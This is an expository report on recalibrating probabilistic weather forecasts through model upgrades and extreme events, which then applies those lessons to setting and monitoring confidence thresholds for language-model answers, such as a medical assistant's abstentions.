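The first statistical corrections were simple linear regressions. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020), a review written largely by staff of European weather services, describes two early kinds. In the Perfect Prog method, which dates from 1959, meteorologists used observations alone to work out how one weather variable depends on others, then applied that relationship to the model's output as if the model were perfect. Model Output Statistics, which Glahn and Lowry introduced in 1972, instead relates the model's past forecasts to the weather that followed. If the model has been a degree too cold at an airport on average, the regression adds a degree. Unlike Perfect Prog, this method ties the correction to one version of one model.

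Human forecasters can be well calibrated too. The US National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the chances stated in such forecasts were close to how often it rained.

An ordinary regression can also produce probabilities, by assuming that future errors will be as large on average as past ones. The forecast is then equally uncertain every day, although some days are easier to predict than others. The ensemble contains information about this. In data on air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005), found a correlation of 0.33 between the variance of the ensemble and the squared error of its mean. Their method, ensemble regression, uses this information. In its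 simplest form, it forecasts a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean,

variance = c + d × ensemble variance.

Here a and b correct the bias, while c and d correct the spread. If the ensemble's spread is unrelated to the size of the error, the fitted d is close to zero and the variance is about c every day. This simple form suits ensembles whose members are interchangeable. Gneiting and colleagues gave each of their five members its own weight in the mean, because the members started from different weather centres' data.

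To find the four numbers, a computer minimises the average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over past forecasts. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt, over all values of t.

Here F(t) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most t, and 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The squared difference is the Brier score for a single yes-or-no question, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature limit. Lower is better. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, note that the score has the same unit as the forecast variable and that for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it has an exact formula:

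CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

The more common way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make past outcomes most probable. It penalises large errors very heavily, and Gneiting and colleagues found that it tends to make the forecast distributions too wide. In their temperature forecasts, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7% when the model was fitted by maximum likelihood and 68.6% when it was fitted with the CRPS.

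For air pressure, ensemble regression had a 16% lower CRPS than an ensemble whose members were corrected only for bias. Correcting only the bias had drawn the members closer together, making that ensemble even more overconfident than the raw one. Ensemble regression also narrowed some forecasts. Its interval was narrower than the range of the raw members in about 28% of the pressure forecasts. In one forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five raw members spanned 13.1 millibars, while the corrected interval with the same nominal coverage spanned only 4.6.

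### A correction that an upgrade makes wrong

Suppose the ensemble for tomorrow afternoon has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 1. A normal distribution with these values gives a 2.3% chance of passing 22 degrees, which is two standard deviations above the mean. But in past data, the model was 1 degree too cold on average, and the true variance on days with this spread was 2.5. The corrected distribution has a mean of 21 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.58. This puts 22 degrees only 0.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of passing it is 26%.

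The values a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.5 would produce this correction. If the ensemble's variance were 3 instead of 1, the same values would give a corrected variance of 5.5 and a chance of about a third.

The difference can change the decision of anyone who acts on a threshold. A warehouse manager who orders extra cooling whenever the chance of passing 22 degrees is at least 20% would order it based on the corrected forecast but not the raw one.

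The weather service then installs a better model that has no cold bias. On a day when the new ensemble again has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 1, the right distribution has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 2.5, and the chance of passing 22 degrees is 10%. The old correction still adds a degree and puts the chance at 26%, so the warehouse orders cooling when it shouldn't. The table also shows the average CRPS for days like this one.

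| | Chance before upgrade | CRPS before upgrade | Chance after upgrade | CRPS after upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.3% | 1.14 | 2.3% | 0.93 |
| Old correction | 26% | 0.89 | 26% | 1.07 |
| Right distribution | 26% | 0.89 | 10% | 0.89 |

The upgrade improves the raw forecasts from 1.14 to 0.93 but worsens the corrected forecasts from 0.89 to 1.07, so users would now do better with no correction.

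### How services handle an upgrade

Large upgrades happen every few years. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists three at the German weather service that drastically changed the systematic errors of its ensemble forecasts, in March 2017, May 2018 and February 2021.

One response is to refit the correction every day on a rolling window of recent forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues tried windows of 19 to 62 days. Errors fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about the same up to 45 days and then rose slowly, probably because the model's bias changes with the seasons. They chose 40 days, a length that Casciaro and colleagues describe as typical.

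A rolling window adapts to an upgrade automatically, but it takes time. In the example, half of the window still comes from the old model after 20 days of new forecasts, so the estimated bias is half a degree and the corrected chance is roughly 18% when it should be 10%. The old model's influence lasts 40 days, plus the wait for outcomes, which is two days for a two-day forecast.

Forty days are also a small sample. With a standard deviation of 1.58 degrees, the estimated bias has a standard error of 0.25 degrees, which is enough to move the 26% in the example to 21% or 32%. The real uncertainty is larger because consecutive days often have similar weather, so they provide less information than 40 independent days.

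A service can instead fit the correction once on a fixed archive of several years, which reduces the noise and covers every season several times. After an upgrade, though, the whole archive comes from the old model, and forecasts from the new model will be a small part of it for a long time.

Reforecasts avoid this conflict. The service runs the new model on past dates for which it already has observations. This produces a long archive from a single model version, with more examples of rare events. Vannitsem and colleagues call reforecasting the ideal solution, but it takes computing time that could otherwise be used to improve the model, for example with a finer grid. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019) reports that ECMWF and the US National Weather Service both produce hundreds of reforecasts every week.

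A cheaper option is to keep the old archive and add an indicator v for the model version, which is 0 before the upgrade and 1 after it:

mean = a + e × v + b × ensemble mean.

In the example, e should be −1, which cancels the degree that the old correction adds. The old forecasts still help to estimate b, c and d, and only e has to be estimated from new ones alone. But after ten days the standard error of e is about half a degree. The indicator also corrects only the mean, so an upgrade that changes the ensemble's spread needs another term in the formula for the variance.

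Demaeyer and Vannitsem try to calculate the new correction before the new model has produced any forecasts. They use a simple correction, α + β × forecast, where

β = standard deviation of observations / standard deviation of forecasts,

α = average observation − β × average forecast.

An upgrade affects these numbers only through the average and the standard deviation of the forecasts. The method has three steps.

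1. Write the upgrade as a small change to the model's equations.
2. Use response theory, which describes how a system's averages react to a small disturbance, to calculate the new average and standard deviation from runs of the old model.
3. Put these values into the formulas for α and β.

In the example, with β = 1, the calculation would show the new forecasts to be a degree warmer on average, and α would fall from 1 to 0 immediately. Demaeyer and Vannitsem tested the method on a simplified two-layer model of the atmosphere, changing the friction in one experiment and the horizontal temperature contrast in another. The method worked well for forecasts up to four days ahead. They present this as a proof of concept. An upgrade that replaces large parts of a model may not count as a small change.

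### Short windows or long archives

Researchers disagree about how much old data to use. The 40-day window comes from a study by Gneiting and colleagues. They wrote that they would ideally have included data from previous years, which is the main alternative, but they couldn't test this because they had only 102 days of forecasts, all from the first half of 2000.

*Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compares a 40-day training window with three other schemes, using several years of ECMWF temperature forecasts for stations in the plains, foothills and mountains of central Europe. The first uses the same window but lets the coefficients move only one step a day from their previous values. The second adds the 81 days around the same date in each earlier year. The third uses all the data and lets the coefficients vary smoothly over the calendar year.

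The schemes that used several years of data did better than the 40-day window at all three types of station, usually even when the data included a change in the resolution of ECMWF's model. Lang and colleagues conclude that reducing noise in the coefficients seems to matter more than adapting quickly.

That can't hold for every upgrade. Suppose a service has 40 days of forecasts from the new model and 81 days from each of four earlier years. Using all 364 days instead of only the 40 cuts the standard error of the estimated bias from 0.25 to 0.08 degrees, but 89% of the cases come from the old model. If the upgrade removed a bias of 1 degree, the estimate from the full archive is wrong by about 0.9 degrees, far worse than the estimate from the 40 days. The archive does better only if the upgrade changed the bias by less than about a quarter of a degree. The limit is higher in practice, because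 successive days aren't independent and the service has to estimate four numbers instead of one. The change that Lang and colleagues studied was probably small enough, relative to the noise, for the archive to do better.

Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, also favour long archives. They fitted corrections to forecasts for 175 German stations using data from 2010 to 2015, then tested them on 2016. For ensemble regression, they fitted a separate correction for each calendar month, using data from that month and the months on either side of it in every year. This worked better than using a rolling window or the whole archive, so an archive helps more when the service uses only the relevant season. But the test year came before the first of the three large German upgrades, so the result doesn't show how well the corrections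 would have worked after one.

Baran and Mihalina trained a neural network on data from all of 2017, and its average CRPS on 2018 temperatures was 0.949. A network they retrained every day on the latest 40 days scored 1.009, and the raw ensemble scored 1.198. The training period may not explain the whole difference between the networks, because the one with less data also had to be smaller.

In their results, however, the 40-day window was better calibrated than the full year. The intervals should have contained 96.2% of the temperatures. They contained 96.2% with the 40-day window and 94.4% with the full year. The short window's intervals were wider, at 7.9 degrees against 6.6, and its central forecasts were less accurate, so its forecasts gave less information. Because the CRPS combines calibration and informativeness in one number, a better score doesn't guarantee better calibration.

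Accounts of what services do also differ. Vannitsem and colleagues report that services typically favour a rolling training period in daily operation, because large archives are hard to store and process and because the models keep changing. Schulz and Lerch describe a fixed one as common practice. The right choice may depend on the variable, since a 40-day window may contain no severe storms.

### Checking the corrected forecasts

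The simplest check is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts by their stated chance and plots how often the event happened in each group against that chance. For calibrated forecasts, the points lie on the diagonal. With the outdated correction in the example, the temperature would pass 22 degrees on only about 10 of every 100 days with a stated chance of 26%, so the point for those days would lie well below the diagonal.

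A service could state the long-run frequency of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated, so a good diagram doesn't show that forecasts are useful. Gneiting and colleagues found that forecasts based only on recent average pressure had the right coverage but were too spread out to be competitive. Forecasters therefore aim for the narrowest distributions that remain calibrated.

The service checks the ensemble's spread with a rank histogram. It records where the observed value ranks among the ensemble members in each forecast, then counts how often each rank occurs. The histogram is flat if the ensemble is calibrated. A U shape means the ensemble is too narrow, so too many observations fall near or beyond its ends. A slope to one side indicates a bias. For a corrected forecast, which is a continuous distribution, the service uses F(y), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the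 observed one. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the outdated correction in the example, 74% of them would be below 0.5.

Schuhen and colleagues used this check on temperature forecasts for 150 sites in the UK and Ireland from the Met Office's 12-member ensemble. They fitted ensemble regression on a rolling 40-day window, separately for each site, each of the four daily model runs and each number of hours ahead. The correction lowered the average CRPS from 0.718 to 0.555 for forecasts up to 12 hours ahead and from 0.792 to 0.636 for those 25 to 36 hours ahead. The histograms were nearly flat, although slightly too many temperatures fell at the cold end. Because the histograms combined all the sites, they could look flat even if forecasts were too warm at some sites and too cold at others.

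The same study shows that a service can keep correcting a forecast after issuing it. If the temperature at nine o'clock is a degree higher than forecast, the forecast for eleven is probably too low as well. Schuhen and colleagues adjusted the forecast for the remaining hours each time a new observation arrived. For the first few hours after a new model run, the adjusted old forecast was more accurate than the new one.

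### Comparing methods through three upgrades

A service also needs to know whether its correction is still the best one available. Arnold and colleagues compared nine kinds of wind-gust forecast at 166 German stations, using data from December 2010 to June 2023. The nine were the raw ensemble and eight corrections, including ensemble regression and three neural networks. The researchers fitted the corrections to forecasts up to the end of 2015, then applied them to the remaining years without refitting, through all three large upgrades.

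An ordinary statistical test is valid for one look at the data, at a time chosen in advance. Someone who repeats it every day will eventually find a difference by chance. Arnold and colleagues use a test that remains valid however often someone checks the data. It resembles a series of bets against the claim that one method has been at least as good as another on average. If the claim is true, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows tenfold is at most 10%. A service can therefore check every day and exclude a method once the evidence against it is that strong. With 90% confidence, the remaining methods include the best one at every point in time.

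When results were averaged over all stations, the raw ensemble dropped out of the set first, and two of the neural networks stayed in throughout. Results at individual stations were less stable. At 56 stations, methods that dropped out almost always stayed out. At 55, some excluded methods returned towards the end of the period, and at the other 55, at least one method repeatedly left and came back. After the February 2021 upgrade, the third neural network returned to the set at a growing number of stations. At a lighthouse in Kiel, three methods, including ensemble regression, became competitive again after a long exclusion. A single test at the end of the period would have missed these changes.

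The comparison is relative, so the set would stay the same if an upgrade made all nine forecasts equally worse. It also averages performance since the start of 2016, so a method's early lead can hide a recent decline. To check whether events given a 26% chance still happen about 26% of the time, a service also needs a reliability diagram of recent forecasts.

### Current practice

Vannitsem and colleagues say a weather service should test a new correction on past data covering several seasons, in a system separate from the one that produces the public forecasts. After launch, the service should keep checking that the results match the trial, and store the forecasts and observations for later use. When the weather model changes, it should run a new trial.

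ECMWF tested several calibration methods at individual stations, and ensemble regression gave the best results for every weather variable. Its headline scores for ensemble forecasts of temperature and precipitation use the CRPS. In June 2026, Baran and Mihalina still counted rolling windows among the most widely used training methods. Since July 2025, ECMWF has run an AI-based ensemble alongside its 51-member physics-based one, and Baran and Mihalina propose comparing how well their correction works on the two ensembles. Each ensemble will need its own fit, because a correction trained on one model's forecasts describes that model's errors.

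## Limits of weather recalibration and what carries over to language models

Weather services can correct ordinary forecasts well because most days resemble many earlier ones. Extreme weather has few precedents, so it is the closest counterpart in forecasting to the novel, high-stakes queries an AI system may receive.

### Few extremes to learn from

Suppose a certain wind speed occurs on one day in 100. A 40-day training window has a 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, chance of containing no such day, and the correction for strong winds is then based entirely on calmer days. Even a five-year archive holds about 18 days with that wind speed, and they may come from only a few storms.

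Beyond the most extreme case in the archive, a correction depends on its assumptions. Ensemble regression gives every temperature some probability, but ordinary days largely determine how much. Some corrections built from decision trees don't assume a particular distribution, but Vannitsem and colleagues point out that these methods' forecasts stay within the range of the training observations, so on their own they can't predict a record.

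Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, measured how ensemble regression affects forecasts of record heat. They fitted it to forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2018 and 2019, then applied it to forecasts for land areas worldwide in 2022. They defined a record as any temperature above the highest value for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017.

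Three days ahead, the raw ensemble's probabilities added up to about 68 expected records for every 100 that occurred, and the corrected ensemble's to about 139. The errors were smaller for temperatures in the hottest tenth, where the figures were 88 and 112. In both cases, the correction turned an underestimate into an overestimate of about the same relative size. It still improved the Brier score for records by 14%, so the forecasts were better overall. The researchers suspect that the normal distribution gives too much probability to such extreme heat. Changes to ECMWF's model after 2019 may also have contributed.

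A service can instead fit the correction to extremes. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) did this for 124 weather stations in the UK in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*. Forecasts of strong winds improved, but forecasts of ordinary winds got worse. Blending the correction for extremes with the standard one reduced this trade-off. The method needed a lot of data, so the researchers sorted the stations into four groups and fitted one correction to each. The operator of a medical assistant could avoid the trade-off by calibrating separately for known groups of queries.

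### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, though the scientists were later acquitted.

Suppose a town floods on 10 days out of 1,000. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of flooding on 12 days, and it floods on six of them. The same forecaster gives a 0.4% chance on the other 988 days, and it floods on four of them. These forecasts are well calibrated. A second forecaster predicts a flood with certainty every day. On the ten flood days, the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.55 and the second's is 0, a perfect score. Over all 1,000 days, the first scores 0.007 and the second 0.99. Judging only the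 flood days therefore favors the second forecaster, whose warnings are useless because they are the same every day.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In a simulation, they took the best possible forecasts and added 2.5 to each one. This raised the mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96 over all cases, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 over the cases with the largest 5% of outcomes. A forecaster judged only on extreme outcomes does best by always forecasting as if the outcome will be extreme. The problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster can then predict most of the extreme ones.

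Training can go wrong in the same way. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues also fitted a correction that gave extra weight to days that turned out windy. On the windiest days, its CRPS was 26.3% better than an ordinary correction's. But over all days, its Brier score for forecasting strong winds was 18% worse, because it predicted them far too often.

The equivalent mistake for a system that abstains is to review only the queries it answered harmfully. A medical assistant that referred every patient to a clinician would rank best by that standard. The database of invented court citations has a similar gap because it lists only failures.

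### Scores that emphasise extremes

The usual remedy is to give more weight to extreme values within each forecast, while still scoring every day. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this with a weight w(t):

score = ∫ w(t) (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt, over all values of t.

If w(t) is 1 above some limit, such as a dangerous wind speed, and 0 below it, only the part of the forecast above the limit counts. On a calm day, any probability the forecaster gave to dangerous winds makes the score worse, so a forecaster can no longer score well by always warning of danger. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the best forecasts scored 0.018 and the exaggerated ones scored much worse, at 0.575. However, forecasts that ignored current conditions and always gave the long-run frequencies scored 0.019, so skill barely improved the score.

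Lerch and colleagues also doubted that weighted scores help detect which of two forecasters is better. In their simulations, tests based on ordinary scores generally did at least as well. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful when someone cares about only one range of outcomes, because a forecaster may be good in that range and poor elsewhere.

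In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) explain that no such score can always distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the most extreme outcomes. They propose two direct checks of calibration for these outcomes. The first compares how often outcomes exceed a high limit with how often the forecasts implied they would. The second tests whether those outcomes exceed the limit by as much as forecast. Forecasts can pass one check and fail the other, and forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still fail either one.

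For forecasts of a single value, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) splits the squared error into a part for ordinary values and a part for extremes. If the forecast is one degree above the threshold for extremes and the outcome is one degree below it, the penalty for extremes is 3, but in the opposite case it is 1. A false alarm is therefore penalized three times as much as a miss, although in most high-stakes uses the miss should be penalized more.

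### AI weather models beyond their training data

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, so extremes beyond their training data directly test how they handle novelty. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained some versions of the FourCastNet model on the full record from 1979 to 2015 and others on the same record with tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or stronger removed. They then tested both on 20 Category 5 storms.

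The versions trained on the full record forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The versions trained without strong cyclones failed. When a forecast began with a storm already strong, they predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts, starting each of five trained models from 51 different states. The central pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals in every forecast, while the real storm's pressure fell below 970 (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

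Agreement between samples can be a misleading confidence score. All 255 forecasts predicted that the storm would stay far weaker than it became, so a rule that abstains when samples disagree widely would probably have accepted them. A general accuracy test would not have revealed the fault either, because the versions trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather.

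Versions trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones could still partly predict them if the training data included strong cyclones from other regions. The same was true of the western Pacific. Training on strong storms from outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure was just as low, probably because they develop differently.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) on actual record-breaking weather. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, on all weather combined, but HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew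 almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near that record.

This comparison risks the forecaster's dilemma because it selects days on which a record fell. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran further tests, some of which counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. But Zhang later worked with Biegert and others on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), which found that the ranking depends on which score is used. The table shows their results for heat records in 2022, for forecasts one to ten days ahead.

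| Model | Records missed | False alarms among record forecasts | Records forecast per 100 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

For every 100 records, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. HRES is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, and Aurora is better otherwise.

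Biegert and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to miscalibration, because the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes. A user could remove much of the difference by changing the forecast temperature at which each model triggers a warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated the forecasts before comparing them and found that AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The recalibration used the same outcomes as the evaluation, so it shows what an ideal correction could achieve. A forecasting service, which has only past data to work with, may achieve less.

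Ensembles allow a fairer comparison, because single-value AI models are usually trained to predict the average outcome, which smooths out extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In forecasts made three days ahead, the AI ensembles improved the Brier score for heat records by 24% and 21%, compared with 14% from ensemble regression. They were also well calibrated without a separate correction: their forecasts implied 103 to 106 records for every 100 that occurred.

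Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble. The share was 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles and 9% to 16% for the corrected physics-based one. On this measure the correction seems to work as well as AI, but only days with a record are counted, so predicting too many records doesn't worsen the corrected ensemble's result.

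Good calibration for heat did not extend to cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, on storms from 2025. FGN predicted storm location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data. But it underestimated peak winds, and rank histograms showed calibration errors. A model that does well on average can also do poorly on rare cases of the same task. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

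These results involve different degrees of novelty, so they conflict less than they seem to. A temperature that breaks the May record in Paris may be ordinary in Madrid, so an AI model can learn about such heat from other places. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from the training data, which left nothing similar to learn from. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out failures beyond the training data. For a language model, too, a query that resembles nothing in its training data is harder than one that is new only to the operator.

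### How the two settings compare

Recalibration depends on conditions that weather services mostly enjoy and operators of language models often lack.

| Condition | Weather forecasts | Language model answers |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the outcome is known | Usually within days | Seconds for code with tests, months for some treatments, never for much advice |
| Whether every forecast gets an outcome | Nearly always, at places with a weather station | Only if someone checks the answer |
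| Whether the event is defined in advance | Yes, such as a temperature above 22 degrees | Often not, so a grader must decide what counts as right |
| How often the case repeats | Daily, though extremes are rare | Often for routine requests, rarely or never for novel ones |
| Whether an archive exists | Decades of observations | Many stored queries, but few with checked answers |
| Whether users change the outcome | No | Often, because they act on the answers |
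| Who verifies | Weather services and outside researchers | Usually the operator, sometimes using another model |

Verification is harder than the weather column makes it look. Weather services estimate past conditions between stations by combining observations with a model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two such estimates from ECMWF for 2022. One contained 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one on the second estimate, while results on the first were mixed. The AI ensembles also did better at 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the records there were still above every member. If the choice of reference can change a ranking even for temperature, it can also change one for medical advice, on which experts may disagree.

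Recalibration needs only scores and outcomes, whatever the subject, which is a reason to learn from weather services. Weather services and language model operators also both have to handle frequent model upgrades. Language model operators have one advantage, because they can write test questions about rare and dangerous situations, whereas weather services have to wait for events such as heatwaves to occur.

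One argument against extending weather recalibration to language models is that their record of outcomes is incomplete. A weather service issues a forecast every day, so its record includes the difficult days. When an assistant abstains, the operator may never find out whether its answer would have been right, and so can't tell whether a lower threshold would be safe. Language models also face outcome shifts, such as new regulations, whereas a record-breaking day obeys the same physics as any other. Finally, even under weather forecasting's favourable conditions, ensemble regression implied 39% too many heat records.

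Weather forecasting shows that recalibration can keep probabilities accurate for familiar cases even as the forecasting model changes repeatedly. But it gives little reason to trust a recalibrated threshold on queries unlike those used to recalibrate it.

### Practices that transfer

The most useful practice to copy is the reforecast. Before releasing a new model version, an operator can run it on an archive of queries with known answers. Suppose the old version of the medical assistant, with a threshold of 0.9, answered 700 of 1,000 archived queries and got 35 wrong, a selective error of 5%. The new version is more capable but assigns higher confidence to its answers. At the same threshold, it answers 850 and gets 68 wrong, or 8%. At 0.95, it answers 720 and gets 29 wrong, or about 4%. The operator can therefore raise the threshold before any patient uses the new version.

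Such an archive takes more work than a weather archive. A single temperature reading is enough to score any forecast of that temperature. But a clinician's note that the old version's answer was right doesn't show whether a different answer from the new version is also right, so the archive needs reference answers. It should include queries the old version abstained on, because the new one may answer them. Someone must update the reference answers when medical guidance changes. And the developer must keep the archive out of the training data, or the new version will look better than it is. Biegert and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on data from 2022, which none of their AI models had trained on.

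Calibration should also be specific to a model version, as a weather correction is. An operator can store the model version, sampling temperature and prompt with each answer, and use a threshold only with the configuration it was set for. This works only if the supplier announces changes or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

Public verification also carries over to language models, and the dispute over record-breaking weather shows its value. All three studies of records used forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public archive, so researchers could use other scores to test an unfavourable conclusion about AI models. The operator of a medical language model can't publish patients' messages, but it could publish the number of answers, errors and abstentions at each level of confidence, for each model version and type of query, and explain who decided which answers were wrong. The figures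 should cover all queries, or at least a random sample, because a list of failures alone would recreate the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel, advice that applies only in part to language models. They found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Language models may also share mistakes, so a second language model is a weaker safeguard than a different kind of check, such as a database of approved doses.

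Daily refitting carries over to language models only where reliable outcomes arrive quickly. It could work for code that a program tests immediately, or for prescription renewals that a physician reviews the same day, although the physician's agreement is not the patient's outcome. Suppose the harm from a wrong answer takes 90 days to appear. The latest 40-day window with known outcomes then covers answers from 90 to 130 days ago. If the operator changed models 60 days ago, all of those answers came from the old model. Daily refitting would correct the new model using only the old model's errors for another 30 days, and some of the old answers would stay in the window for another 70. If nobody ever learns the outcomes, the operator cannot refit and has to rely on archived questions with answers that experts have checked.

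## Which monitoring would catch a calibration failure

An operator can correct a threshold only after discovering that it has stopped working. Several kinds of monitoring could reveal the failure. The easiest needs only the incoming queries, and the hardest requires finding out what happened to the people who asked. In general, the easier the monitoring, the more kinds of shift it misses.

### Tests for changed inputs

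A drift test compares recent queries with those in the calibration set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of many methods listed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), does this for a single number, such as message length, by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the old messages and 48% of the new ones have fewer than 20 words, the gap is at least 0.08. For whole texts, an operator can train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones. If the classifier beats chance on queries held out of training, the mix of queries has changed.

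These tests detect covariate shift, and also label shift if it changes the mix of messages. But as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* points out, the changes they detect may not affect performance, and a busy system's queries change all the time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found significant differences in real users' prompts over time, between user groups and between regions.

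With 100,000 messages in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level raises an alarm when the gap between the two cumulative distributions reaches about 0.006. A new kind of query that makes up 0.1% of the traffic can create a gap of at most 0.001. The test would therefore react to a slight change in message length but miss the arrival of a rare and dangerous kind of question.

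Some methods are designed to ignore harmless changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that monitors how much several predictive models disagree, instead of monitoring the inputs themselves. The reasoning is similar to that of PQ learning. If models that fit the past cases also agree on the new ones, the change is less likely to matter. On standard test data and hospital records, the method raised few false alarms when shifts did not make the model worse. It can still miss a failure if all the models make the same mistake.

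### Abstention rates and scores

Any system with a threshold can record its scores and abstentions with almost no overhead. If the medical assistant receives 10,000 queries a day and abstains on 30%, the daily rate varies by chance by only about half a percentage point, so a jump to 33% would be noticeable within a day.

Tracking the size of prediction sets is the best low-effort monitor for score shift. When Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated language models in the wrong settings, the prediction sets shrank enough for an operator to notice easily. They also used the scores to infer which setting the model was running in. For each question, their method calculates how large the prediction set would be under each of twelve cut-offs, one per setting. It uses the pattern of sizes to narrow down the possible settings, then applies the most cautious cut-off among those that remain. Half of the 10%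 error allowance has to cover the risk of ruling out the true setting, so the sets can be larger than if the method had used the most cautious of all twelve cut-offs.

A change in the abstention rate is hard to interpret, however. The rate may rise because the system is correctly declining harder queries or because it has become needlessly cautious, and it may fall because the model is better or more overconfident. A steady rate does not prove safety either. In the satellite image tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the classifiers still answered almost every query under the heaviest cloud, and most of those answers were wrong.

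### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator can also try to estimate the error rate from the scores. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple method called average thresholded confidence.

1. On past cases with known answers, find the cut-off at which the share of scores below it equals the error rate.
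2. On new cases, count the share of scores below the same cut-off. That share is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the medical assistant answers 1,000 past queries without abstaining and gets 120 wrong. If the 120 lowest scores fall below 0.62 and the rest do not, the cut-off is 0.62. If 210 of the next 1,000 queries score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 21%. To estimate the selective error instead, the operator would use only answers that cleared the abstention threshold. Garg and colleagues report that the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on image and text data.

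The scores don't have to be calibrated, as long as the share of low scores keeps tracking the share of errors. A score shift breaks this link. For example, lowering the temperature leaves fewer scores below 0.62, which reduces the estimated error rate even though the model is no more accurate.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested this kind of estimate on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Their method starts with the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step of an answer and calculates the entropy,

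H = −Σ p log p,

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A small classifier learns from statistics of these values to predict whether an answer is right, and the average prediction over a group of questions is the group's estimated accuracy.

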